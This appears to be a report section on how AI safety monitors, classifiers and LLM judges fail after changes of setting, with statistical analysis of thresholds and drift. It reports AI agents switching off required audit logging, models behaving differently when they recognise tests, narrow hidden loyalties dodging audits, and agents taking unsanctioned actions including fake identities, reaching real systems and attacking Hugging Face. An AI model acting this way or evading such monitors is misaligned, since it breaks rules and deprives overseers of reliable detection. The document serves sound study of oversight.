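A threshold carried over to a new setting can also stop a monitor from raising alerts. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, studied groups of AI agents that exchanged messages before making a decision. In one task, the agents configured software under a rule that audit logging must stay on, and an agent switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. In the other task, agents made 1,800 decisions about requests such as refunds and broke no rules.

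Three leading commercial models read the messages and the rules before each decision and scored the risk of a violation. Chidichimo chose each model's threshold on episodes with neutral instructions, taking the lowest score at which at least 95% of warnings were correct. He then applied that threshold to episodes where the agents had an incentive to break the rule or were under pressure. The table also includes an alarm he designed. Recall is the share of violations that received a warning.

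| Monitor | Precision | Recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 1% | 1% to 72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 81% | 66% | 11% to 76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, excluding refusals | 78% | 75% | 29% to 87% |
| Chidichimo's alarm | 99% | 81% | 75% to 84% |

With GPT-6 Astra, every warning was correct, but there were only about four for some 400 violations. Astra's scores had an AUROC of 0.96 over all episodes, the same as Gemini's and higher than the 0.90 of Chidichimo's own alarm, so poor scores don't explain the shortage of warnings.

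The wide interval shows that the threshold was unstable. When Chidichimo repeatedly resampled the episodes and chose a new threshold each time, Astra's recall varied from 1% to 72%. The neutral episodes contained only about 100 violations, and few of Astra's scores may have been high enough to meet the 95% target. If so, a handful of episodes could determine whether the threshold was usable or so high that almost nothing crossed it. The rule for choosing the threshold may therefore have lowered recall as much as the change of setting did.

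Leakage would have hidden the problem. Chidichimo also calculated how each monitor would perform if it issued exactly as many warnings as there were violations. Astra's precision and recall were then both 72%. But no operator could set that threshold in advance, because it depends on knowing how many violations will occur.

The comparison gives Chidichimo's alarm an advantage because the alarm uses the deciding model's own probability of taking a particular action, while the commercial monitors had to predict another model's behaviour from the messages alone. To use the alarm, an operator needs access to the deciding model and has to name the action beforehand. Claude also declined to score 649 of the 4,200 decisions. When Chidichimo counted each refusal as a warning, Claude's precision fell to 28% and its recall to 27%. Operators should decide how to treat refusals before they calibrate.

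### When the model under a classifier changes

Some safety classifiers read a language model's embeddings instead of its answers. Updating the model can change the embeddings, so that the classifier receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026) with a classifier for toxic comments. They trained it on embeddings from small Qwen models, then added random noise to the embeddings without retraining the classifier.

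The classifier's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90 without noise and fell to 0.5 at a noise setting of about 0.02. Its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and more than 70% of its errors had a confidence above 80%. Sahoo and colleagues call these silent failures, because an operator who relied on the confidence scores would think the classifier was still working.

The result is less alarming than it looks, because the paper's formula for random noise produces much more noise than the paper describes. The paper says the noise turns each embedding by about 1 degree. But the formula adds an independent error of 0.02 to each of at least 896 numbers in a vector of length 1. For 896 numbers, the combined error has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which turns the embedding by roughly 30 degrees. The paper includes no tests of real updates and cautions that these may change embeddings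 in other ways.

An operator could also detect the failure by tracking confidence and comparing any change with its noise floor. Confidence in a yes-or-no classification lies between 50% and 100%, so its standard deviation is at most 25 points. Even at that maximum, an operator who compared about 55 comments from before the update with 55 from after it would detect a 12-point fall 80% of the time.

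A fall in confidence does not prove that accuracy has fallen, because the comments may have become harder to classify. The operator can usually detect a failure this large by labelling a few comments. If the classifier used to be right 80% of the time, the operator can label 20 comments after each update and raise an alarm if the classifier gets 12 or fewer right. This would detect a fall to 52% accuracy about 83% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

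### When the judge changes

Replacing the judge can worsen detection as much as replacing the model. Nesen and colleagues rewrote their scoring instructions to suit OpenAI's o3, the judge that Target uses. With the new instructions, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.53 for GPT-5 and from 0.86 to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with the original instructions, the best threshold on a scale from 1 to 10 was 3 for o3, 2 for GPT-5 and Gemini, and 5 for the older Mixtral.

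By contrast, Nesen and colleagues report good results when they kept the judge and the threshold but moved from recommendations to search results, changing only the task description. A new task did less harm here than a new judge. However, both tasks involved matching products to what shoppers wanted, so they are more alike than, say, toxicity and deception.

Li's fixed set of human-rated answers can reveal that the provider has changed the judge without announcing it. If the operator has stored the baseline model's answers, the new judge can score them again, which puts the baseline and current models on the same scale. The operator still needs new null runs to reset the threshold, because the new judge may be noisier or make different errors.

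### When a model recognises the test

Validation also assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as behaviour that changes when a model infers that it is being tested. If a model recognises a share *r* of the test prompts and behaves perfectly on those, a true failure rate of *p* will appear as (1 − *r*) × *p*.

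Suppose both versions in the example with 400 prompts recognise half of the prompts as tests. The baseline rate of 5% then appears as 2.5%, and any drift looks half as large as it is. Because the noise falls by less than half, the minimum detectable drift rises from 3.8 points to about 5.5. The breach level is only 5 points above the baseline, so the test can no longer reliably detect drift before a breach.

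The error is worse if the new version is better at recognising tests. Suppose the old version recognises none of the prompts, so its measured compliance rate is the true one, 5%. An update raises the true rate to 12%, but the new version recognises 60% of the prompts. The measured rate is then 4.8%, and the model appears slightly safer than before. Adding more prompts of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty around 4.8% without correcting the error.

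The usual checks would not expose this. In a null test, hiding affects both samples equally. Tests with known doses measure power on models that drifted because they were trained on harmful data, and those models may not hide anything.

An evaluator can look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but will miss any that the model doesn't write down. Training models not to express such thoughts may make recognition harder to detect. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made its reasoning harder to monitor.

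More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they can cause real harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested agents built on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with real internet access. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, agents created fake identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code.

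A model might also behave worse when it believes it is being tested, so evaluation awareness could bias a measured failure rate in either direction. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking exercises, after being told that they had no internet access. If the models thought those systems were part of the exercise, the failure rate in such tests may be higher than in ordinary use.

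A model can pass a test without recognising that it is being tested. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that harmful behaviour is hard to detect from outside the model when it is narrow and rarely triggered.

### Why warnings failed in deployed systems

When a deployed model gets worse and no one responds in time, the remedy depends on why. If the test results changed but stayed below the threshold, the operator needs a lower threshold or a more precise test. Changing the threshold would not help if no test measured the behaviour, and better statistics would not have helped if people received a warning but went ahead anyway.

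Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025 are mainly an example of tests that were not sensitive enough. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping bugs. The longest began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. Anthropic began releasing a fix on 4 September.

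The company says its evaluations did not capture the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It does not attribute the failure to a threshold being set too high.

The early stage was hard to detect because so few requests went to the wrong servers. If Claude fails 5% of a test's questions normally and 50% on the wrong servers, sending 0.8% of requests there raises the overall failure rate by only 0.36 percentage points. Detecting that rise would take about 47,000 prompts before the change and as many after it. At the peak, the rise is 7.2 points and 180 prompts are enough, provided they pass through the same routing as users' requests. Under the same assumptions, sending ten short prompts directly to the wrong servers would usually have revealed the fault. Anthropic has since promised more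 sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its live systems.

The delay in acting on users' complaints was closer to a threshold problem. The complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. A lower threshold for investigating would have saved time, but it would also have led Anthropic to investigate more harmless fluctuations.

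Tests can miss a change in behaviour that none of them measures, as happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The results of those tests generally looked good, and so did those of a trial with a small number of users.

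That trial was a poor safeguard because of a problem related to leakage. OpenAI had trained the update using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it judged such trials partly by the same kind of rating. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings could improve as the model became more sycophantic.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It began restoring the earlier version four days after the release started. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases based on testers' judgement even when the measurements look good.

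It is harder to establish whether anyone ignored a warning before the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into part of Hugging Face's live infrastructure. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. An independent laboratory found that, as early as March, AI agents had been probing public data providers for weaknesses when ordinary ways of getting data failed.

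Related behaviour therefore existed four months before the attack, but this does not show that anyone recognised it as a warning at the time. To establish that, investigators would need dated records of who saw the behaviour, how they interpreted it and whom they told.

Lemieux and Abouzeid also draw on research into how organisations come to treat repeated anomalies as normal. Operators of a drift monitor can make the same mistake if they recalibrate it by adding each unexplained alarm to their examples of normal behaviour. The threshold then rises, and the next similar event may not trigger an alarm.
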